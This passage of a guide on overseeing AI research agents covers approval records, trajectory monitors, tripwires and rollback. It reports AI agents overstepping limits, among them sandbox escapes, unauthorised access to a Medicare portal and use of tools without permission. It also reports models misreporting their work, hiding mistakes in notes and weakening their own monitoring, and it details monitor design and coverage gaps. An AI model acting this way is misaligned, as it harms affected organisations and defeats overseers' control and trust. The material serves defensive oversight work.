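Apollo's task comes closest to checking a whole safety case. Apollo will assess the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

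OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

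These terms are better than those of a pilot over the summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI reported that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

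Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams as well. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

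OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But on the published terms, OpenAI has not kept the pledge. Access that lasts six weeks or four months is not permanent, and employees don't normally need clearance to talk to a colleague. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

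Approvers could still use the assessments at a gate, provided they treat each one as evidence for a narrow claim. Even a favourable report from METR on one training run would be little evidence about the next run, and no evidence about whether OpenAI follows its own approval rules. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a refused release

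OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. However, Jain, by then described as head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

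In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and used outside tools, even when this might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra: it did not always accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done. The two faults are worse together because a user who receives a false report may never learn that the agent acted without permission.

The gain and the loss may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A developer that judged research agents mainly by how many tasks they finished could have promoted this model for the persistence that made it overstep.

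The published accounts name no individual or committee that made the decision. Jain explained it, and Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether somebody used a veto or the managers agreed. OpenAI hasn't given the scores or the pass mark either, so it's hard to judge how far the model fell short. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that go to users, so the refusal doesn't show what the company would allow its own staff to do with such a model.

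OpenAI is keeping the base model, the version from before the training that produced GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. It will look for the root cause and use further reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This plan is sensible, but retraining makes the old tests weaker evidence. A successor trained to behave well in situations like those in the tests may pass them without behaving better elsewhere, so the next decision should depend partly on tests that played no role in the retraining.

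### An approval record for Stage 2

The company in the running example has now finished its tests and a 15-day supervised trial. Its conduct tests can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean about one failure every two days at 60 tasks a day. Because the company can't claim that the agent makes no mistakes, it claims that it can undo them. All the results in the record are invented for this example.

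| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Step | Stage 1 to Stage 2, for the current model, scaffold and files only |
| Claim | For 30 days, the agent will do no damage that the company cannot undo within a day |
| Evidence | 300 conduct tests in separate scenarios, no failures; 38 of 40 sabotage attempts caught; 300 trial tasks, in which two jobs exceeded their GPU budget |
| Argument | The agent has no route to outside networks, the main branch, the monitor or the grading code, and a person checks every task, so mistakes should stay on branches the company can restore |
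| Approved | Merging to experiment branches, up to 60 tasks and 300 GPU-hours a day, with full review (about 15 staff hours a day) |
| Held | Launching cluster jobs without a person's approval, until a program enforces a limit per task and 50 further jobs have stayed within it |
| Refused | Reducing review to 20%; the team may apply again after 1,800 reviewed tasks |
| Remaining risk | The safeguards could miss up to 15% of sabotage attempts |
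| Dissent | The security lead objects that a single model made all 40 attempts; the team will repeat the test with another model before renewal |
| Approvers | The training lead, who answers for incidents, the security lead, and a senior engineer from another team; each signs by name and can veto |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or at once if the model, scaffold or files change |

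## Monitoring during a stage and the tripwires that stop work

Under the approval record for Stage 2, a person spends about 15 minutes checking each task. If a task consists of 500 actions, such as running a command or editing a file, the reviewer has less than two seconds for each. The reviewer can judge the result and skim the log, but only after the agent has finished. The company therefore also needs automated monitoring while the agent works, and rules for when to stop it.

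### Why approving single actions is not enough

Many safeguards for AI assistants handle one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This suits an assistant that does a few things and then waits. At the full volume planned for Stage 2, agents would take 100,000 actions a day (200 tasks of 500 actions each). Approving them all at ten seconds each would take 278 hours.

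Even with unlimited approvers, the company would miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. Suppose the agent has to raise a language model's score on a test. It reads the test questions, supposedly to check their format. It writes a file to the training folder, as it does all day, and then starts a training job. If the file contains the test questions and answers, the higher score is worthless. Someone approving the three actions separately, perhaps hours apart, would have no reason to refuse any of them.

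Trajectory monitoring examines the whole sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions to see what it is leading to. OpenAI adopted it after the trial in which its long-running model got past limits, sometimes through steps that each looked acceptable. The monitor checks during the session for signs that the model is evading a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues.

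OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The comparison is rough because a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a rerun. The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model could kill on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. On a machine running several people's experiments, the same command could destroy days of work.

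A trajectory monitor can flag a sequence of actions only after some of them have been taken, which may be too late. The company should therefore also block single actions that would do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset. It could check every action before it takes effect, as Anthropic does on its main internal platform, but this slows the agent down. An agent that takes ten actions a minute completes a 500-action task in 50 minutes, and a two-second check on each action would add about 17 minutes. It would be faster to check only deletions, spending and changes to permissions in advance, and leave the rest to the trajectory monitor.

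### OpenAI's chain of monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring, followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing power to screen a lot of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for patterns associated with misbehaviour. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. It is still studying how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity they clear. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and staff use of Codex go straight to the second layer, NDTV Profit reports.

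In the second layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened from the full record and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other data from outside the conversation. This helps because the agent's own account can be wrong, and a network log may show a connection the agent never mentioned.

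When OpenAI introduced the multistage system in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. By late October, high-priority alerts typically arrived within 15 minutes where paging was enabled, according to NDTV Profit, and some critical alerts paused the work automatically.

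OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the amount varies substantially. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October. If the same percentage applied, monitoring that work would cost $480 a day.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of recent research, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used low-compute probes followed by a language model, but to catch people seeking dangerous help. This suggests probes are practical, but neither company's paper addressed whether a model could learn to evade them during training. A company that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal activity, so it would have to start with the reviewer model.

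OpenAI also keeps the monitors' findings out of the model's training rewards, for the same reason that its guidelines keep the chain of thought from automated graders. It has seen agents keep misbehaving while hiding it from their written reasoning. When a monitor flags a training example, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. Training may continue to reward the misbehaviour as a result, but using the monitors' findings to penalise it could make the monitors useless. A company that doesn't train its agent can make a similar mistake by rewriting the instructions until the alerts stop. It may only have found wording that makes the agent write less about what it is doing.

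### How many alerts are false

Suppose one of the day's 100,000 actions is harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, the company gets 0.9 true alerts a day and about 100 false ones. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

*hd* / (*hd* + (*N* − *h*)*f*)

where *N* is the number of actions, *h* the number of harmful ones, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here the share is just under 1%, even though the monitor is right about 999 harmless actions in every 1,000.

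Checking 100 alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, and reviewers who almost never find anything will start to skim. The company can add a second check that removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 5 false alerts and 0.8 true ones a day, which take about an hour and a half to check. About one alert in seven is now true. But the two checks together catch only 81% of harmful actions, because the second one sometimes discards a true alert.

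An agent that did something harmful every day would be unusually bad. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the company can expect one harmful action every five days. Over those five days, it can expect 25 false alerts and 0.8 true ones, so only about one alert in 32 is true. As the agent improves, that share falls, and people have more reason to stop taking the alerts seriously.

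These rates are invented. Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI has published no detection rates. OpenAI says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on the related models Terra and Luna, but it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference. A developer that switches to another monitoring model to save money should therefore measure the new model's detection rate.

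Diario TI reports that false alarms also prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work. Alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour, while most others do so only during working hours. Paging is off for staff use of Codex. The agent in the running example does similar work to Codex, so a developer that copied these settings would page nobody about it.

### What an agent can do before somebody stops it

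An agent that takes ten actions a minute can take 600 during OpenAI's two 30-minute windows. That is more than a whole task takes in the running example, so the agent could finish one task and start the next before anyone paused it.

The delay can be longer, because the first window starts only once the monitoring has found something. For frontier training and Codex use, OpenAI is moving towards reviewing the agent's activity at least every 30 minutes. If a harmful action happens just after a review, another half-hour may pass before the next one, raising the total to 900 actions.

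The company also runs about seven agents around the clock, since 200 tasks a day at 50 minutes each take 167 hours. Together the agents can take 4,200 actions an hour. Pausing one may not be enough if the others have the same fault or have received messages from it.

How much response time matters depends on what the agents can do. The company can probably undo an hour of bad changes if the agents can only change experiment branches, but if they can send email, a single action can do permanent harm. The company should therefore either withhold permissions that would let agents do irreversible harm before it can respond, or respond faster.

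An automatic pause is the obvious way to make it faster, and the amount of agent time lost depends mostly on false alarms. If each of the five false alerts a day stops one task for 30 minutes, the company loses 2.5 hours of agent time out of 167, or 1.5%. Without the second check, it would lose 50 hours to 100 false alerts, or 30%. Even with the check, pausing all seven agents for each of the five alerts would lose about 10%. The company can therefore pause a single task at every alert that passes the second check, but should pause all seven agents only on more serious evidence.

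OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause work automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, Diario TI reports. This would be a clear improvement on the existing rule, which relies on people to pause work, so work can continue if nobody answers.

### Evidence from real incidents

When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That is plausible. The misalignment monitors were not running on that evaluation in July, so even mediocre ones might have helped.

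But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The company also expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the monitors had to find, so the replay can't show how well they would detect an unfamiliar incident.

The 30-hour margin also depends on somebody seeing the alert. The July incident happened during an evaluation, and according to Diario TI, people can be paged at any hour only for frontier training. If an evaluation alert came at six on a Friday evening and nobody saw it until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours would have passed, more than twice the margin.

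Business Today also reports the 15-minute alert in the September breach. This alert is better evidence of how quickly the monitors can work because it came during a live training run. However, it is only one case, and a breach the monitors missed might never have been discovered.

Besides the gaps they found in their pilot review, outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could reach only about 75% to 94% of what internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the monitors in the calculation above covered only 75% of actions, the share of harmful actions they caught would fall from 81% to 61%.

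The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI said in November that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so the coverage figure is probably out of date. It is less clear whether all the vulnerabilities have been fixed. Diario TI reports that METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed them all, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still under way. METR also found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security systems.

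An agent can also weaken its monitoring without any attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents did so during ordinary engineering work, and that neither case triggered an immediate page to the security team or an automatic stop. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically terminate any work that lacks adequate monitoring.

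### Hard tripwires

OpenAI's planned termination rule is a tripwire. A complete tripwire specifies an observable condition, a threshold, an automatic consequence, who may override it and a time limit. "Stop the agent if it behaves suspiciously" specifies only a vague consequence, and two people could disagree about whether the agent's behavior was suspicious.

A hard tripwire stops work after a single event, whatever the reason for it. Contact with a forbidden network is a good trigger because a firewall outside the agent's machine can record it. The company should count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, because an agent that has tried to get out may try again by another route. The company should find out why the agent tried before that happens.

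This rule will sometimes stop harmless work, because many programs check for updates when they start, and each check would trip the wire. The company should find these programs during Stage 0 and switch off their update checks. Exempting the update address instead would leave an unwatched route out of the sandbox.

Losing monitoring should also be a hard tripwire. The monitor can send a signal every few seconds to the system that runs the agents, and that system pauses them if the signal stops. The company loses some work whenever the monitor crashes, but the pause protects it whether a crash, a careless employee or an agent stopped the monitoring.

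Hard tripwires cover only events that somebody thought of in advance and that a program can record. They would miss the agent that copied test questions into the training folder, unless the company had made a rule about those files.

### Statistical tripwires

When most flags are false, one flagged task is weak evidence that the agent has become less safe. A rise in the rate of flagged tasks is better evidence. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across the steps of a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. The post gives no rate at which a run has to stop, so the flags serve more as a warning than as a tripwire.

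To set a threshold, the company needs to know how much the daily number of alerts varies by chance. Suppose it averages five false alerts a day, each from a different task and independent of the others. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution. The table shows how often each threshold would stop work by chance, and how soon it would catch a doubling to ten alerts a day.

| Threshold | False stops | Average time to catch a doubling |
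|---|---|---|
| 10 flagged tasks in a day | About one a month | About 2 days |
| 13 flagged tasks in a day | About one every 16 months | About 5 days |

A weekly threshold of 50 flagged tasks would cause a false stop only about once every two years, and would almost certainly catch a doubling in flagged tasks by the end of the first full week. The company could use a daily threshold of 13 to catch sudden jumps and the weekly threshold to catch smaller increases that last.

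The rate can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. If researchers give it longer projects, for example, the monitor has more actions to flag in each task. OpenAI warns that changes in users, tasks and settings make it difficult to compare models, and they also make it difficult to compare weeks. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks can show whether the agent behaves differently on the same work. Because the cause is uncertain, the tripwire should reduce the agent's permissions and start an investigation rather than end the project.

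The company should also set the normal rate when it opens the gate and leave it unchanged. If it recalculated the rate every month, a slow rise would gradually become normal and never trigger the tripwire.

A sudden fall in alerts is suspicious too. If the monitor averages five alerts a day, a day with none should happen by chance only about once in 148 days. The monitor may have stopped working, or somebody may have changed its settings. The company can check by running a recorded incident through it every morning and confirming that the alert arrives.

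### Overrides and time limits

The company in the running example could adopt these tripwires for Stage 2:

| Condition and threshold | Automatic consequence | Who may override | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt to contact a forbidden network | Pause all agents | Security lead and an engineer from another team, jointly | Agents stay paused until both sign |
| No signal from the monitor for two minutes | Pause every agent it covers | Nobody while the monitor is down | Agents stay paused until the monitor passes a test |
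| One alert that passes the second check | Pause that task | A reviewer from outside the project | Task ends if nobody clears it within four hours |
| 13 flagged tasks in a day, or 50 in a week | Return all agents to Stage 1 permissions | The Stage 2 approvers, unanimously | Any override lapses after seven days |

The person waiting for an agent's results shouldn't decide alone whether it may continue. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions leaves this decision to the user. This is practical for minor mistakes in the user's own project, but much less suitable after contact with a forbidden network, because other people are also in danger and the user has an incentive to believe the alert is false. Staff with no stake in the result can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call team did in June when it let the cybersecurity test continue after an alert. The company therefore requires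 two signatures for the most serious tripwire.

Paused work should never restart just because nobody responded within a time limit. If an alert comes at night, the task stays paused and may end, so at most the work on that task is lost. An override also needs an expiry date, or an exception for one job can become a standing permission.

The company should record every override and what the investigation found. If people clear the same kind of alert 20 times in a month and never find a problem, the condition is probably too broad, and the company should rewrite it before people start clearing those alerts without looking. It should make that change at a scheduled review with the approvers present, not while an agent is paused and somebody is waiting for its results.

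## Preparing the rollback plan

A tripwire that returns the agents to Stage 1 permissions prevents further damage but does not undo what they have already done. The company may then have to roll back running processes, credentials and permissions, code and data, the model version, and later work built on the agents' output. The order matters because restoring an old copy of a system can bring back a problem the company has just fixed.

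The company has to prepare for a rollback before it gives the agent new permissions, because it can only restore a snapshot (a saved copy of files or of a whole machine) that it has already taken.

### Stopping what is running

The company first stops the model from producing new requests. OpenAI's Control Room does this for research work, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room gives each job its own identifier, and the software that runs the model needs Control Room's permission for each response. Once somebody stops the job, the software no longer gets that permission. Stopping takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. An agent that takes ten actions a minute can take about six more in that time. OpenAI also checks constantly for models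 running outside Control Room.

Stopping the model does not stop the programs it has already started. A training job may keep running for days on the cluster, and a scheduled command may start at midnight. The company also has to stop every process under the agents' accounts, including those of subagents. It should suspend the virtual machines rather than delete them, since their memory may hold the only evidence of what the agents were doing.

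To confirm that everything has stopped, the company should look at the cluster's own list of jobs, its GPU use and its network traffic. If a GPU that only the agents use is still busy ten minutes later, something is still running.

### Cancelling credentials and permissions

Next, the company cancels the agents' passwords, keys and tokens, including any that the agents created or found. It also has to end open sessions, because an agent may stay logged in after its password changes. If an agent shares a key with other programs instead of having its own identity, cancelling the key stops those programs too, so staff may want to delay.

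The company can confirm this step by trying the old credentials and checking that they fail. It should then compare the agents' remaining permissions with the written list for Stage 1, in case an agent gained permissions that nobody listed.

It has to repeat both checks after restoring any system from a snapshot, because the snapshot may contain old credentials and settings. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on what goes wrong when agents return to a saved state, cites one such case. In Vault, a program that stores secrets, single-use tokens reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

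### Restoring code and data

Suppose that 12 of the agents' 60 daily tasks at Stage 2 end in a merge, and the company finds a serious fault 10 days after it entered the code. By then the agents have merged 120 changes. The reviewers need 30 minutes to recheck each change, twice as long as the first review, because they missed the fault the first time. Rechecking all 120 takes 60 hours, or a full day's work for eight people.

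The approvers opened Stage 2 on the claim that the company could undo any damage within a day. With only three reviewers, the company can't do that if it reviews the changes before removing any. It should remove all 120 at once, then put back each one that passes review. Some good work will be missing for a week or so, and anything people have built on it may stop working.

If a test can reproduce the fault, the company can find the change that caused it much faster. It tests the version halfway through the 120 changes, then repeats this on whichever half contains the bad change. Seven tests are enough, because 2⁷ is 128. This works well for an ordinary mistake, but if the company suspects sabotage, finding one bad change is a reason to distrust the other 119, so it still needs the 60 hours.

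The company can return code to any earlier version in the repository's history, provided the agents have no permission to rewrite that history. Datasets, databases and machine settings often have no such history, so restoring them depends on snapshots. If the company keeps daily snapshots for 7 days, the oldest one on day 10 dates from day 3. That snapshot already contains the fault and 36 of the 120 changes, so none of the snapshots can restore the state before the fault.

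The company therefore has to keep snapshots for longer than

*D* + *C* + *s*

where *D* is the time it takes to detect a fault, *C* the time it takes to decide what to do, and *s* the time between snapshots. With 10 days to detect, one to decide and daily snapshots, that is 12 days.

Nobody knows *D* in advance, and it varies enormously. OpenAI's monitors flagged its September breach within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, but in another case, in Australia, OpenAI took up to 54 days to document what its agent had done. Keeping snapshots for 90 days would cover a delay that long with about a month to spare. If the company stores only the daily changes, and these total 10 gigabytes a day, 90 days of snapshots need about 900 gigabytes on top of the first full copy, which is cheap compared with the GPUs.

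The agents must not be able to delete or alter the snapshots. When the company takes a snapshot, it should record a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. After restoring the files, the company can compare their checksums with the recorded ones and run its usual tests. It should restore to a separate machine first and keep the faulty version for the investigation.

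### What undo systems for agents have achieved

Researchers have built systems that take such snapshots automatically, mainly to help agents recover from their own mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that saves a checkpoint every time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint includes the agent's files and its context, the text the model is working from. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint. The system then restores the files and context and adds the agent's note about what went wrong.

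Zhuang and colleagues tested an agent using GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. It succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8% of the time when it could rewind. They also retried 50 failed runs both ways. Continuing rescued 8% of them, and rewinding rescued 30%. They built the 82 tasks themselves, but rewinding also raised success on an existing set of tasks from 78.7% to 83.1%.

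One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. When it carried on, it made new broken files that didn't match the originals. When it started again from the beginning, it recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. When it rewound to just before the mistake, it kept the repairs and completed the task.

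Partial rollback could be worse than none. An agent that never rewound succeeded 62.2% of the time. The success rate fell to 43.9% when the system restored the context but not the files, and rose only slightly, to 65.9%, when it restored the files but not the context. A developer who restores a repository but leaves the agent with notes about the abandoned version will probably see similar confusion.

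These results come from agents that were trying to finish a task. The agents decided when to rewind and how far, and a separate program told them when their work had failed. An agent that is hiding something has no reason to rewind its work, so after a tripwire fires, people have to choose which checkpoint to restore.

They also have to be more careful with the agent's notes. Notes from the failed attempt helped in the experiment, but they can also preserve a fault. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training in which it told its future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found this pattern in roughly 2% of Sol's internal summaries. An unreleased model in the GPT-6 Astra family put instructions to disregard developers' messages in 27 of its own summaries.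 If the company restored the code but left notes like these in place, the agent could misbehave again on its first task.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of these weaknesses, lists several places that a rollback has to clean. Deleting messages from a conversation does not undo file changes or requests the agent has sent. A complete rollback also has to remove the abandoned steps from the session history, undo what the agent saved to its long-term memory, and clear leftover data from the server that runs the model.

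### When undoing repeats the damage

AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder, so it cannot undo a message the agent has already sent. The restored agent may also send the message again. *ACRFence* gives the example of a bank transfer. When the agent is returned to the moment before the transfer, it has no record of having paid, so it pays again. Banks can reject duplicates by their reference number, but the model generates a new number, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate one.

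*ACRFence* cites an industry study which found that three widely used frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK, had no built-in protection against repeated actions. It also lists reports that the undo function in Cursor, a coding tool, reversed the work of unrelated agents. These reports are a good reason to give each agent its own branch.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two remedies. The developer can keep a record of every outside action that has taken effect and check it before a restored agent acts. The developer can also record a compensating action in advance, such as a refund for a payment, and carry it out during the rollback, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

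A simpler precaution is to hold outside actions in a queue until a person or program has checked them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this reduced irreversible mistakes. At Stage 2 the agents have no route to outside networks, but they can launch cluster jobs, and a restored agent could repeat a job it had already launched. The company should therefore keep the record of launched jobs outside the agents' machines.

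Research on rollback is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a mechanism for undoing effects on outside systems. The survey attributes part of the gap to missing records, since nobody can reverse an action's consequences if the agent's system never recorded them.

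### Returning to an earlier model

Restoring files won't fix a fault in the model, so the company also needs the previous model and the scaffold, instructions and settings used with it. A company that rents its model should check how long the supplier will keep the old version available.

The team running the agent should clear the agent's notes before switching back to the older model, or that model will read what the newer one wrote. To confirm the switch, the team can check the version number in the server's logs, then rerun a fixed set of tasks and compare the results with those it recorded when the older model was in use earlier. The older model gets only the permissions that its own approval still covers.

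An older model isn't always safer. OpenAI found the notes about hiding mistakes in a much smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's summaries than of Sol's, so a company that rolled back from Astra to Sol because of another fault would probably see more of them. Before Stage 2 opens, the company should list the faults that the older model shares with the current one. For those faults, it needs a different model or no agent at all.

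### Tracing what came from the agent

The hardest part of a rollback is undoing work that other people and programs have built on the agents' output. Suppose an agent merges a faulty data-cleaning script on day 1. On day 4, a researcher uses the script to prepare a dataset. On day 6, someone trains a small model on that dataset, and on day 8 the model starts grading other models' answers. Removing the script on day 10 does not correct the dataset, the trained model or the grades it has given.

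IT之家 reports that OpenAI, in its September guidelines, recommends that developers be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove the effects. The outline of the guidelines in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists "rollback ability" alongside pausing. Without records of these uses, a developer can stop a misaligned model and still train its successor on data the model produced.

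The company can do this by recording, with every output, the model, task and inputs that produced it. A search for the faulty script then finds the dataset, the small model and the grades. If the company's jobs produced 500 files in those ten days and only 30 descend from the script, it doesn't have to check the other 470. It should rebuild the 30 files in the order they were created, because a model retrained on the uncorrected dataset would have the same fault. It has finished when a new search finds nothing from the faulty line still in use.

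The investigation also depends on the agents' transcripts. Tamper-proof storage protects them from accidental edits as well as from the agents, according to The Indian Express. If an agent could delete the record of a merge from its transcript, the company might not undo that merge. The company should keep transcripts at least as long as it keeps snapshots.

Some of the conclusions and decisions people base on an agent's work are never recorded in a file. Transformer warns that a model could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards false leads. A researcher who reads a false report that an idea failed may drop the idea. The company can record which reports its main research decisions relied on and reopen those decisions during a rollback, but it will probably miss some affected decisions.

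### What nobody can undo

A developer can delete something its agent has published, such as the results that an OpenAI model posted on GitHub, but other people may already have copies. The developer can replace a leaked password but can't make a competitor forget a research idea. It also has no right to enter another organisation's computers to clean up after its agent, so the owner has to know about the problem and do the cleanup.

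In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and gained unauthorised access to files there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

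| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

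OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted anything. The damage may have been slight, but the agency needed its own evidence to be sure. An organisation that kept its logs and snapshots for 60 days would have had none left from June when the email arrived. A developer that delays telling an affected organisation can leave both of them less time to investigate before records are deleted.

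The first delay, of up to 54 days, occurred because neither OpenAI nor the government detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already documented the incident. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

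OpenAI emailed the agency's inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for nearly 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email was sent. A developer should have a named contact where possible, telephone about anything serious, and treat a notification as incomplete until a person confirms receiving it.

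OpenAI has since set deadlines for telling the public about misbehaving models. It allows six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and up to 12 for those that need a closer look, The Free Press Journal reports. Cases that involve other organisations take longer. The extra time makes sense for publication, since details of a weakness could help attackers before the owner fixes it, but it would be a poor rule for private notice, because the owner can't fix the weakness until somebody reports it.

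A developer also tends to wait until it understands what happened before reporting an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan in which staff determine the root cause, scope and impact, then gather information from the investigation for any report to the authorities. But an affected organisation needs only the date, the address of the system and a telephone number to save its logs.

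### Whether people can still do the work

A rollback plan may work technically but disrupt work too much to use. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. If agents write 80% of a company's code, about the share that Anthropic reports for Claude, withdrawing them would cut output to a fifth, assuming people kept writing at the same pace. The loss might be smaller, because people who no longer have to review agents' work could write more themselves. But they would also have to maintain a lot of code that none of them wrote.

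This dependence affects the decision to roll back as well as how much output a rollback loses. A manager who would lose most of a team's output has a strong reason to call an alert a false alarm. A company that relies this heavily on its agents can still withdraw them for an afternoon, but may find it very hard to withdraw them for a month.

Repairs can depend on agents too. An agent would speed up the 60 hours of review, but the company can't use the model it suspects. It could keep a model from another supplier ready at Stage 1, where it can propose corrections but not merge them. The model costs little while idle, but somebody has to test it beforehand.

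People also lose skills they don't use. For each important part of its code, the company could name two people who can explain and change it without an agent. It could also have the team work without agents for one day a month. If the team gets almost nothing done that day, the rollback plan would fail, and the company can slow the handover of work to agents until people can manage without them.

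### Rehearsing the plan

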